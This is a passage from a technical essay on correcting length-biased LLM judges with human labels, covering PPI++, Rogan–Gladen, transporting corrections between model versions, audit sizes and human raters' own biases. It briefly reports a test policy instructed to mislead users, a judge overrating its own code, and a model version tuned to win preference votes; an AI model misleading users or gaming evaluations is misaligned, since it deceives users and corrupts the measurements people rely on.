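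To tell a θ of 48% from an even 50%, the 95% margin can be no more than 2 points. For PPI++ this requires

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.186}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

labels, compared with about 2,400 for labels alone. Even that is a bare minimum. The estimate will fall above 48% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, she needs about 3,700 labels with PPI++ or 4,900 without the judge.

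She needs far fewer labels to discover that the judge's 56% is wrong. About 230 give an 80% chance that the corrected interval excludes 56%. That is often the more useful finding, because it stops her from releasing B because of a 6-point gain that doesn't exist. But with a margin of about 5.6 points, she still won't know whether the change is slightly harmful or slightly helpful.

The extra judged pairs can't reduce these numbers indefinitely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat optimally tuned PPI++ when verdicts are binary, the labelled pairs are a random sample, and the method uses only the verdicts and labels. Even with unlimited judging, each label counts for at most

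$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human one. In the example ρ² is 0.253, so the limit is 1.34.

If the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The table applies this formula to detecting a 2-point difference with an 80% chance of success.

| Judge's agreement with people | 70% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
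|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that each label can count for | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Human labels needed | 4,100 | 3,700 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 930 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most closely matched models in MT-bench, which corresponds to the least favourable column. The agreement rates in the right-hand columns may be unattainable for open-ended questions, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

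Length bias has little effect on these figures. If the judge still agreed with people on 75% of pairs but its errors favoured A and B equally, 400 labels would give an estimate as precise as 529 labels would without the judge, instead of 536. The correction removes a consistent lean towards B with almost no loss of precision, whereas scattered mistakes make each verdict less informative. So if the developer rewrites her judge prompt to reduce length bias, she will need fewer labels only if the judge also agrees with people more often.

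### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that an LLM judge can at most double the effective number of human labels when it is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. More exactly, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. Suppose also that the judge catches all 10 wrong answers. Its 10 mistakes must then be rejections of correct answers, so half of its 20 rejections are false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. Most of the judge's 90% agreement comes from approving the answers of a model that is usually right.

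The developer's comparison doesn't meet the condition, because her judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs and B's score is only 48%. Closely matched models score near 50% against each other, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. A good enough judge could therefore more than double the value of her labels, but with this judge the general limit of 1.34 applies.

In tests that Dorner and colleagues published in 2024, judges seldom reached a factor of 2. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible factor was close to 2 for some models but below it for all of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was often much lower, and exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The measured factors may be out of date, but the formula applies to any judge.

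Using the judge's probability instead of a plain verdict helps, because a 51% preference for B then counts less than a 99% one. When Dorner and colleagues did this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, precision improved for every model they evaluated. The factor by which the judge reduced the number of labels needed rose slightly above 2 for a model five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for frontier models. Larger reductions are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

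### How many pairs to judge for each label

A judged set of a few thousand pairs is large enough to get most of the possible gain. If the set has 805 pairs, as AlpacaEval does, and the developer labels 400 of them, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 458 human labels would give alone. If she labels 400 of 4,000, the equivalent is about 518 labels, close to the maximum of 536.

By the price estimates quoted earlier, a human verdict costs about $1 or more and a judge's verdict costs 1 to 5 cents. With ten judged pairs per label, she needs about 3,800 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point loss, which is 1,100 fewer than without the judge. But the 38,000 judge verdicts cost roughly $380 to $1,900, which could be more than the saved labels would have cost. With three judged pairs per label, she needs about 4,100 labels, which is 800 fewer than without the judge, and the judge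 verdicts cost only $120 to $610.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) found the same diminishing returns in product search, when estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more labelled queries would have. The judging cost $946, or more than $50 for each labelled query it replaced. But 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same precision, presumably for about a twentieth of the cost.

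Divekar also used 100 labels and 8,400 judge verdicts to rank three versions of a live search system. The judge alone couldn't distinguish the three, because it overrated them all. A test on real customers confirmed the ranking, and the version ranked first increased daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

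### Working with a few dozen labels

The formulas above assume large samples, and the estimate of λ is unreliable when there are few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package for evaluations with fewer than a hundred items or only a few human labels. The package shrinks its estimate of λ when labels are scarce and allows for the remaining uncertainty. It reports no corrected results below 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

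Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which a set of human labels was worth as much as a set about 1.5 times as large without the judge. Below 0.2, a judge isn't worth the trouble. For evenly matched models, those thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. The judge in the example falls between them.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations is close to the reverse of the developer's problem. A student adds style rules to a system prompt so that an interview coach gives shorter, plainer feedback. The data are synthetic, with a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25 and a judge whose length bias is large enough to cancel it. On 60 practice sessions, the judge's scores give a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After the student labels 15 items per version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from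 0.53 to 2.32.

Fifteen labels were enough here partly because the simulated judge tracked the human scores closely apart from its length bias. A score out of 25 also gives more information than a win or a loss, so the developer shouldn't expect 15 win-or-loss labels to show whether a 2-point difference is real. Despite its bias, the judge in this example looked trustworthy, with an agreement score of 0.83. In Arawjo's wider simulations, a biased judge with very high agreement on binary verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) still produced false findings about 37% of the time without correction.

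With a small calibration set, the judge and the raters may also agree on every pair. PPI would then treat the judge as perfect, though 30 matching verdicts could occur with a true error rate of several per cent. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs per condition, one with a mistake in each direction. The added pairs leave the estimated bias at zero but keep the interval from becoming too narrow.

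*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) handles scarce labels differently, by restricting how bad the judge can be in the maximum likelihood fit. Suppose people prefer B on 19 labelled pairs and the judge picks B on 16 of them. If we assume that every value of q1 was equally likely before we saw these labels, there is a 75% chance that q1 lies between about 71% and 90%. The fit can use only values in that range, and q0 is restricted in the same way. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

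The restriction stops a small, unlucky calibration set from pulling the estimated error rates to implausible values, but it introduces some bias if a true rate lies outside its range. With 75% ranges, the chance that at least one of the two true rates falls outside is about 44%. Shen and colleagues accept this because they want the smallest average squared error, not an unbiased estimate. Their method reduced that error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike, which is equivalent to adding about 10% more labels. A developer who needs a reliable estimate of a small change might reasonably prefer PPI++ and a wider interval.

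### Correcting long and short answers separately

Neither correction needs to know about length, but using it can make the judge's verdicts more informative. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's probabilities until they match human labels within each of many groups. The groups can overlap, and they can include pairs whose first answer is longer and pairs whose first answer is shorter. For a group g, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* defines the judge's bias as

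$$\max_I \left|E\big[H-f \mid g,\; f\in I\big]\right|,$$

where f is the judge's probability that people prefer a given answer and I is a band of probabilities, such as 70% to 80%. If the judge gives B an average probability of 75% on pairs in that band where B is longer, but people prefer B on only 63% of them, the bias is at least 12 points. The procedure lowers those probabilities and then looks for other groups and bands with large gaps.

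The method can also find patterns that nobody has named, because it works from embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. The paper proves that this controls the judge's bias on an unnamed group if the embeddings capture enough about either the group or the judge's errors on it. Naming the group removes that condition, so it makes sense to label which answer is longer. On five benchmarks, the method reduced calibration error for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions.

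The average of perfectly calibrated probabilities would equal θ on pairs like those in the calibration set. Some error remains in practice, so the developer should still use the adjusted probabilities as the judge's verdicts in PPI++ and correct them with labels not used in the adjustment. Chen and colleagues describe the ideal version of this, which predicts the human label from the prompt, the answers and the judge's verdict. Better predictions raise ρ². But fitting the predictor also takes labels, and a developer with only 200 may do better to use them all for the plain correction.

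Stratifying by length difference is a simpler option. Suppose B's answer is much longer on half the pairs, where the judge overrates B by 16 points, and only slightly longer on the rest, where the judge is right on average. Overall, the judge overrates B by 8 points. A random sample of 30 pairs could easily include 18 from the first half, which would raise the expected estimate to 9.6 points. Drawing 15 pairs from each half prevents this.

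But stratification reduces the variance of plain PPI by less than 3% in this example, because most of the variation is between individual pairs, not between the two halves. Its main benefit is that she can see where the judge goes wrong. Stratifying by the judge's confidence may save more labels. Shen and colleagues did this in a version of their method and reduced the squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

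### Which pairs to label

All these corrections require the labelled pairs to be representative of the rest. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose them at random. If the judge scores each answer separately, people should label both models' answers to the same prompts, so that the comparison stays paired.

Teams often choose pairs in other ways, such as labelling those that are quickest to decide or sending people only the ones on which several judges disagree. Suppose 60% of the developer's pairs are easy and the judge overrates B by 2 points on them, while on the disputed 40% it overrates B by 17, for an average of 8 points. Labelling only easy pairs would give a corrected win rate of 56 − 2, or 54%, and she would still think B was better. Labelling only disputed pairs would give 39%, making a slight loss look like a large one. More labels of the same kind would narrow the interval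 without correcting the estimate.

Checking only the judge's wins for B is just as misleading. People agree with 70% of those verdicts, so the judge appears to overrate B by 30 points, which would reduce B's win rate from 56% to 26%. But people also prefer B on 20% of the pairs where the judge picked A, so she needs labels on some of those too. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all pairs gives B a win rate of 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20%, or 48%.

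She can therefore label a larger share of some kinds of pair than of others, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection above zero and she weights each label by the inverse of that chance. If three-quarters of her labels came from the pairs with the large length difference, an unweighted average would put the gap at 12 points and θ at 44%. Weighting gives the correct gap of 8 points. With a convenience sample, she doesn't know the chances of selection, so she can't calculate the weights.

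Labels collected only where corrected and uncorrected verdicts differ can help the developer choose between the two, but they aren't the random sample needed to estimate θ. Labels used to improve the judge are also unsuitable. If the developer reads the disagreements in her calibration set, rewrites the judge prompt until most of them disappear, and then measures the remaining gap on the same pairs, the judge will look more accurate on those pairs than on others, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments like this count as tuning, and advises setting aside separate pairs for it before looking at any of the data.

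## Whether a correction made for one model holds for the next

The developer has paid for 400 human labels on B's answers and used them to correct the judge. She then rewords the system prompt again, producing B2. Running the judge on B2 is cheap, but another 400 labels would cost at least $400 and take days, so she would like to reuse the first 400.

Human labels stay quite useful when the judge changes, because an evaluator can run the new judge on the answers people have already labelled. Fiedler notes that some practical guides recommend this. A change of model is harder, since people have labelled model B's answers but not those of the next model, B2. The evaluator can carry over only what she learned from the labels about the judge's mistakes, and that helps only if the judge makes similar mistakes on B2. Transport means that a correction learned from one model's answers remains correct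 for another's.

A correction made for one model can fail for the next even if the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, distinguish this failure of transport from distribution shift, in which the prompts change. A new model can answer the same prompts in a different style. If its answers are longer, for example, a judge with a length bias will err differently on them.

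### Correcting a longer version with the old error rates

Suppose B2's answers are even longer than B's, but users like them no better, so θ against A is again 48%. The extra length makes the judge pick the new version more often, whether or not it is better. Its rate of picking B2 when B2 is truly better, q1, is 86%, up from 82% for B. Its rate of picking A when A is truly better, q0, is 60%, down from 68%. The judged win rate is

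$$p = 0.48 \times 0.86 + 0.52 \times 0.40 = 62.1\%.$$

If the developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates, she gets

$$\frac{0.621 + 0.68 - 1}{0.82 + 0.68 - 1} = 60.2\%.$$

A 2-point loss still looks like a 10-point gain after the correction. With B2's own error rates, the same formula would give 48%.

She could also reuse the labels by subtracting the 8-point gap between judge and people that she measured on B. Or, since people preferred B on 70% of the pairs where the judge picked it and on 20% of the rest, she could apply those shares to the judge's verdicts on B2. The table compares these methods on B2 and on B3, a different version that is as long as B but has better content. The judge's error rates are the same on B3 as on B.

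| Estimate | B2: longer, true rate 48% | B3: better, true rate 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 58.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen with B's error rates | 60% | 53% |
| Subtracting B's 8-point gap | 54% | 50.5% |
| Applying B's shares of 70% and 20% | 51% | 49% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right for B3, the kind of case Lee and colleagues recommend it for. This is why people are tempted to reuse error rates. The last method looks best for B2, but mainly because it pulls every estimate towards B's 48%, which happens to be B2's true rate too. The same pull turns B3's real gain into a loss. No method is right in both columns, and the developer can't tell from the judge's verdicts which column applies to her model.

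### How the correction enlarges a mismatch

Fiedler derives the error that comes from using one model's error rates on another. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the new rates minus the old ones, and J is the old Youden's J, the error in the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}.$$

For B2, the error is (0.48 × 0.04 + 0.52 × 0.08) / 0.50, or 12.2 points. The change in the error rates raises the judged win rate by 6.1 points, and dividing by a J of 0.50 doubles that. If the developer compares B2 with B, which are equally good, the judge's uncorrected result is off by 6 points and the result with the shared correction is off by 12. With a J of 0.25, the same changes in q1 and q0 would produce an error of 24 points.

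A different formula wouldn't avoid dividing by J. Even when the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference it measures is J times the true difference, so recovering the true difference means dividing by J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ reduces to Rogan–Gladen when labels from one model are used to correct another. The PPI++ multiplier λ was 0.51 when the developer had labels on B itself, but it has to be 1/J, or 2, if she uses those labels to correct B2. So as the judge gets worse, λ grows instead of shrinking towards zero.

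Length bias is an unfavourable case for this formula because a stronger preference for the longer answer raises q1 and lowers q0, so the two terms add together. If one model's answers are just harder to judge, q1 and q0 both fall and the terms partly cancel.

### A correction that made the wrong answer more confident

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the true labels. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. In the shared design, Qwen was the existing model with labels and Gemma 3 was the new model without labels.

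On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
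| PPI++, own labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, own labels, twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The judge's uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign, and the shared correction moved it further from the truth, with intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3, so its error rates on Qwen predicted its error rates on Gemma 3 very poorly.

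PPI++ with each model's own labels had the right sign but was about 9 points too high, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. Fiedler links this to the poor quality of the judges. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPI++ is right on average however bad the judge is, if the labelled questions are a random sample. All these results come from one random split of the questions. With a weak judge, the PPI++ estimate depends mostly on how the models did on the labelled part, so an unlucky split would produce this kind of miss.

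In mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still showed it clearly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ with separate labels showed it about 1 point behind, with intervals that included zero.

These judges assessed whether an answer was correct, and Fiedler didn't study the effect of length. The results show how badly a correction can fail when it is made for one model and applied to another of similar strength, but not how often a change in length causes such a failure.

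### What a comparison of J can miss

Fiedler proposes trusting a shared correction only if J is reasonably high for both models and ΔJ, the difference between their values of J, is close to zero. He treats an interval for ΔJ that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient. The mathematics results support his view that it is not sufficient, since both judges met that condition.

For length bias, ΔJ is a weak check. Between B and B2, J falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, because the rise in q1 offsets half of the fall in q0, yet the shared correction is off by 12 points. Fiedler's results for engineering questions show the same pattern in real data. Mistral Large accepted more of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's (71% against 65%) and rejected fewer of Gemma 3's wrong ones (64% against 80%). ΔJ was −0.10, with an interval that included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by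 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

The developer should therefore compare q1 and q0 separately, which is also on Fiedler's reporting checklist. She would still need a lot of labels. With 400 on each version, the difference in q0 between B and B2 has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than the true difference of 8.

Any such check also needs labels on the new version, which the developer had hoped to avoid. Fiedler acknowledges that this reduces the number of labels saved, but suggests that once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a calibration. But a developer who keeps changing her prompt is always evaluating a version outside that set.

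### Including length in the correction

If the judge's errors change because answers get longer, the developer can let the correction depend on length. Suppose that on half of B's pairs, B's answer is only slightly longer than A's, with a q1 of 78% and a q0 of 76%. On the other half it is much longer, with rates of 86% and 60%. These average to the 82% and 68% that she measured. If B2's answers are much longer on every prompt, she can use the second pair of rates alone, and Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 48%. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of about 13 points, because only 200 of her 400 labels come from the much longer half. Shen and colleagues take a similar approach in a version of their method that lets the judge's error rates vary between regions of the output.

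Landesberg and Narayan use a smoother version of this idea. Their method predicts the score an expensive reference would give an answer, using a cheap judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length. It first fits a flexible curve to the score and length, ranks the answers by that curve, and then requires the final prediction to rise with rank. Unlike ordinary length control, it learns how to adjust for length from the reference scores, so it keeps any credit the reference gives for extra words.

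The test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations of Llama models, which the paper calls policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. Three others used the same model with a new random seed, a reworded system prompt, or instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The fifth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge.

| Method | Pairs of models in the right order | Typical error on a 0–1 scale |
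|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90.9% | 0.0828 |
| Corrected, without length | 91.8% | 0.0223 |
| Corrected, with length | 94.4% | 0.0256 |

Including length improved the ranking but made the estimated levels slightly less accurate. The ranking figures include the misleading model, but the error figures don't. Four of the ten pairs contain that model and should be easy to order, so most of the ranking mistakes probably came from the other six.

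The 95% intervals computed from the judge's uncorrected scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Intervals computed from corrected scores contained it only 15% to 52% of the time when they ignored the uncertainty from estimating the correction with a limited number of labels. Repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the correction, along with adjusting for the remaining average error, raised this to about 95%.

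However, the "true value" in this benchmark was a score from GPT-5, and no person rated the answers. The study shows that a cheap judge can learn to predict an expensive one. If GPT-5 also gives too much credit for length, the correction will preserve that part of the bias, and the intervals will be centred on a biased value. Landesberg and Narayan say that in production the reference would typically be human ratings or business outcomes.

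Even with human labels, a correction that includes length will work for a new model only if answers with the same length and judge score are equally good whichever model wrote them. Suppose B writes long answers when a question needs a long explanation, while B2 pads every answer. A 500-word answer from B2 will then be worse than a 500-word answer from B with the same score, and a correction made for B will overrate B2's answer.

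### Verbose and terse targets

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The comparison used three targets (verbose, terse and contrarian), GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the same number of labels for both methods. The average J was 0.41. Their method had a typical error of 0.4 points, with a margin of 1.5 points. Rogan–Gladen had a typical error of 6.1 points at its best setting, with a margin of 13.6 points.

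Most of this advantage is in precision. Rogan–Gladen is a weak baseline at such a low J, and it uses only the judge's yes-or-no verdict, while their method uses the judge's probability. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. These figures pool the three targets, but even if every miss fell on the verbose one, coverage there would still have been about 87% or more, assuming each target had an equal number of runs.

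Rogan–Gladen did better than predicting the reference from the judge's verdict when the calibration set's win rate differed from the test set's. The first answer won about half of the test pairs. When it won 30% of the calibration pairs, the prediction method's estimates were 14 points too low, and when it won 70%, they were 14 points too high. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points. As with B3, the prediction method fails when the overall win rate changes, while Rogan–Gladen fails when the judge's error rates change, and a new model can easily change both.

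### Testing the average error on the new model

Landesberg and Narayan's main proposal is to test transport instead of assuming it. Let f be the prediction from the old correction and Y the reference verdict. The correction gives the right average for the new model exactly when

$$E_{\text{new}}\left[\,Y - f\,\right] = 0.$$

The developer would label a random sample of B2's pairs, subtract the predicted verdict from the human verdict on each pair, and test whether the average difference is zero. If she had used B's shares of 70% and 20% as her predictions, the true average would be −3 points, because those shares predict 51% for B2 and the correct figure is 48%. This directly tests the error she cares about, whereas ΔJ can be small when that error is large.

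In the Chatbot Arena benchmark, the correction learned on the base model passed this test for the reseeded model, the larger model and the reworded prompt. The result for the reworded prompt is encouraging because the developer is making that kind of change. The correction failed for the misleading model, whose answers the corrected judge overrated by an average of 31 points out of 100 (a difference of −0.31). In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points relative to unit tests, so a correction can also fail because of how the judge is related to the model it grades.

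A correction can pass the test because its errors cancel. Suppose it overrates B2 by 6 points on requests for explanations and underrates it by 6 on short factual questions, and each type makes up half of the prompts. The average error is then zero. If requests for explanations later grow to 80% of prompts, the same correction will overrate B2 by 3.6 points on average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups or bands of scores separately and repeating the test over time, but each of these needs more labels.

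### A judge that tracks quality can still mislead

Such tests are necessary even when the judge's scores correlate strongly with human ratings, because of the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome one cares about, such as a laboratory result in place of a patient's survival. In the surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the change makes the outcome worse.

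Suppose that among model A's answers, each additional point from the judge goes with an average of 0.8 more points of usefulness. A new version pads every answer, which raises each score by 0.5 and lowers each answer's usefulness by 0.1. Using the old relation, the developer would predict a 0.4-point gain in usefulness instead of the actual 0.1-point loss. Because padding shifts every score equally and every answer's usefulness equally, the correlation between the two stays the same. Rechecking that correlation on the new version would therefore not reveal the error, but the average difference between actual and predicted usefulness would, since it is −0.5 points.

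### What an audit of 50 to 200 labels can detect

Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit of about 50 to 200 labels for each new model. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the error and on how much human verdicts vary around the predictions. For the developer's win-or-loss labels, the variance around the prediction is about 0.186, the same as for PPI++. With n labels, the smallest average error that the test will detect 80% of the time is

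$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.186}{n}}.$$

| Labels on the new version | Error detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 2-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | 6% |
| 100 | 12 points | 7% |
| 200 | 8.5 points | 10% |
| 400 | 6 points | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 31% |
| 3,700 | 2 points | 80% |

An audit of 50 to 200 labels has almost no ability to detect a 2-point error, given that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. These figures are slightly optimistic because the calculation leaves out any error in the old correction.

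An audit of that size can catch large failures. About ten labels would usually be enough to detect the misleading model's 31-point error. If the developer had used B's error rates on B2 and got 60%, 200 labels would give her about a 93% chance of detecting that human judgments differ from that figure, and 50 labels would give her about a 41% chance. Graded scores need fewer labels when they vary less. If human scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points around the predictions, 200 labels will usually detect an error of 3 points.

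Passing the audit therefore doesn't establish that the correction holds for the next model. To show that the error is under 2 points, the developer would need the whole 95% interval for the average difference to lie between −2 and +2. Even if the true error were zero, she would need about 4,900 labels to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval. That is more than the 3,700 she would need to estimate B2's win rate from scratch and detect a 2-point loss.

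The audit labels are more useful as a new calibration set than as a pass-or-fail test. Landesberg and Narayan mention adding the average difference back to the estimate, but they prefer a full recalibration because the simpler fix corrects only the average. The simpler fix is enough for the developer, because a win rate is an average. The result is plain PPI with the old correction's predictions in place of the judge's verdicts. With 200 labels on B2, the estimate has a margin of about 6 points, which is too wide to separate 48% from 50% but would normally rule out 60%. The estimate also doesn't depend on the judge treating B2 as it treated B.

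## Whether human labels measure what users gain

Every correction so far uses human verdicts as the standard. If the raters also give too much credit for length, the corrected win rate will still be biased toward longer answers, however carefully the developer sampled her pairs.

Let h be the share of prompts on which human raters prefer B, and keep θ for the share on which B actually serves users better. The judge's error then has two parts:

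$$p-\theta = (p-h) + (h-\theta).$$

A calibration set measures the first part but contains no information about the second, because nobody recorded what happened to the people who used the answers.

In the running example, h is 48%. Raters would favour B on 45% of prompts at equal length, so its extra words add 3 points. Assuming the raters are right at equal length, θ is 45% if the extra words are worth nothing. But if the extra words are worked steps that raters skim and students rely on, they might be worth 6 points, which would make θ 51%. The votes are the same in both cases, so more labels would only narrow the interval around 48%.

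### Voters prefer longer answers too

The data that first led Dubois and colleagues to leave length uncontrolled, because people showed similar biases, came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that used language models to simulate human feedback. Chatbot Arena provides more detailed evidence. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, fits a regression to its public votes. The probability that the left-hand answer wins is

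$$\text{logistic}\Big(\beta_L-\beta_R+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where the β's are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference between the answers on a style feature, and γ measures how closely votes follow that feature. The features are length and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold phrases. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores 0.02, while 40 against 20 scores 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the features to make their coefficients comparable.

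In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis with emoji counts and tone added.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, markdown only | 2024, length only | 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 0.014 |

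Length has by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Much of the apparent preference for lists is associated with length, since the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, the length coefficient implies that when two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time. B's answers, at 40% longer than A's, would have a length score of 0.17 before normalising. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for instance, the extra length would raise B's win rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

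Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

People share other biases with LLM judges. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that when the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026, voters favoured the model on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term to its regression for each effect.

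### Misled voters or better answers

The length coefficient may reflect voters taking length as a sign of care or knowledge because they can't check most of what they read, or it may reflect longer answers helping them more. The regression can't separate these explanations. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. It describes its analysis as observational and says it hoped to run randomised trials.

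Such a trial would show whether length itself changes votes, but not whether the longer answers are better. If people chose a padded answer over the original 56% of the time, the padding might have impressed them or made the answer easier to follow.

Some evidence suggests that raters overlook substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a bias in favour of answers with factual errors. Developers can also tune a model to win votes. Arena said, in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised "to optimize for human preference". That version ranked lower when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

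But style is sometimes what the user wanted. In the same analysis, answers with a very negative tone beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Controlling for tone takes away the chatbot's credit for following such requests. Style also had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, so Arena went back to an uncontrolled ranking for web search in August 2025.

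Both explanations probably hold for some voters and some prompts. The developer's decision depends on how often each one holds, which she can't determine from the votes.

### Predicting human votes without reading the answers

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues tested how often a program could match a benchmark's labels using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Guessing would match 50% of the labels. The program matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench, whose designers varied the style of every pair.

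Only the MT-Bench figure is based on human votes, since the labels in the other three sets come from how the pairs were built. That figure matters for interpreting the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and MT-Bench's experts, because a program that ignores content gets about halfway from guessing to 85%, although the two figures come from different selections of votes.

That doesn't prove that the voters were judging by appearance, since good answers may look different from bad ones. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the MT-Bench votes largely reflect a preference for length. In the two cases where they could apply a program trained on one label set to another, its agreement beyond chance was only 0.16 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to one label set rather than a general preference for long answers.

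### Ratings that follow expectations

Users' ratings of a model can also depend on what they expected from it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use on three tasks: recreating an image, drafting a message for a job application and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page about the model. The page described the model accurately for a third of them, a better model for another third and a worse one for the rest.

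The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they actually used, not on how it was described. But the change in their ratings after using the model had almost no relation to that quality. The standardised coefficients for work quality were −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for perceived intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. The changes in ratings were more strongly related to whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively) and to gains in the user's own confidence (0.47 and 0.36).

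The true contrast is probably less sharp than the measured one, for two reasons. First, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the raters' scores correlated with one another. Such noise pulls the coefficient for performance towards zero. Second, asking whether a model met expectations is close to asking for a rating of it.

The developer can avoid most of this problem by hiding which model wrote each answer, as she already does when collecting her calibration labels. It remains a problem for thumbs-up ratings from users who have just read an announcement of an improved model.

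### More than one defensible verdict

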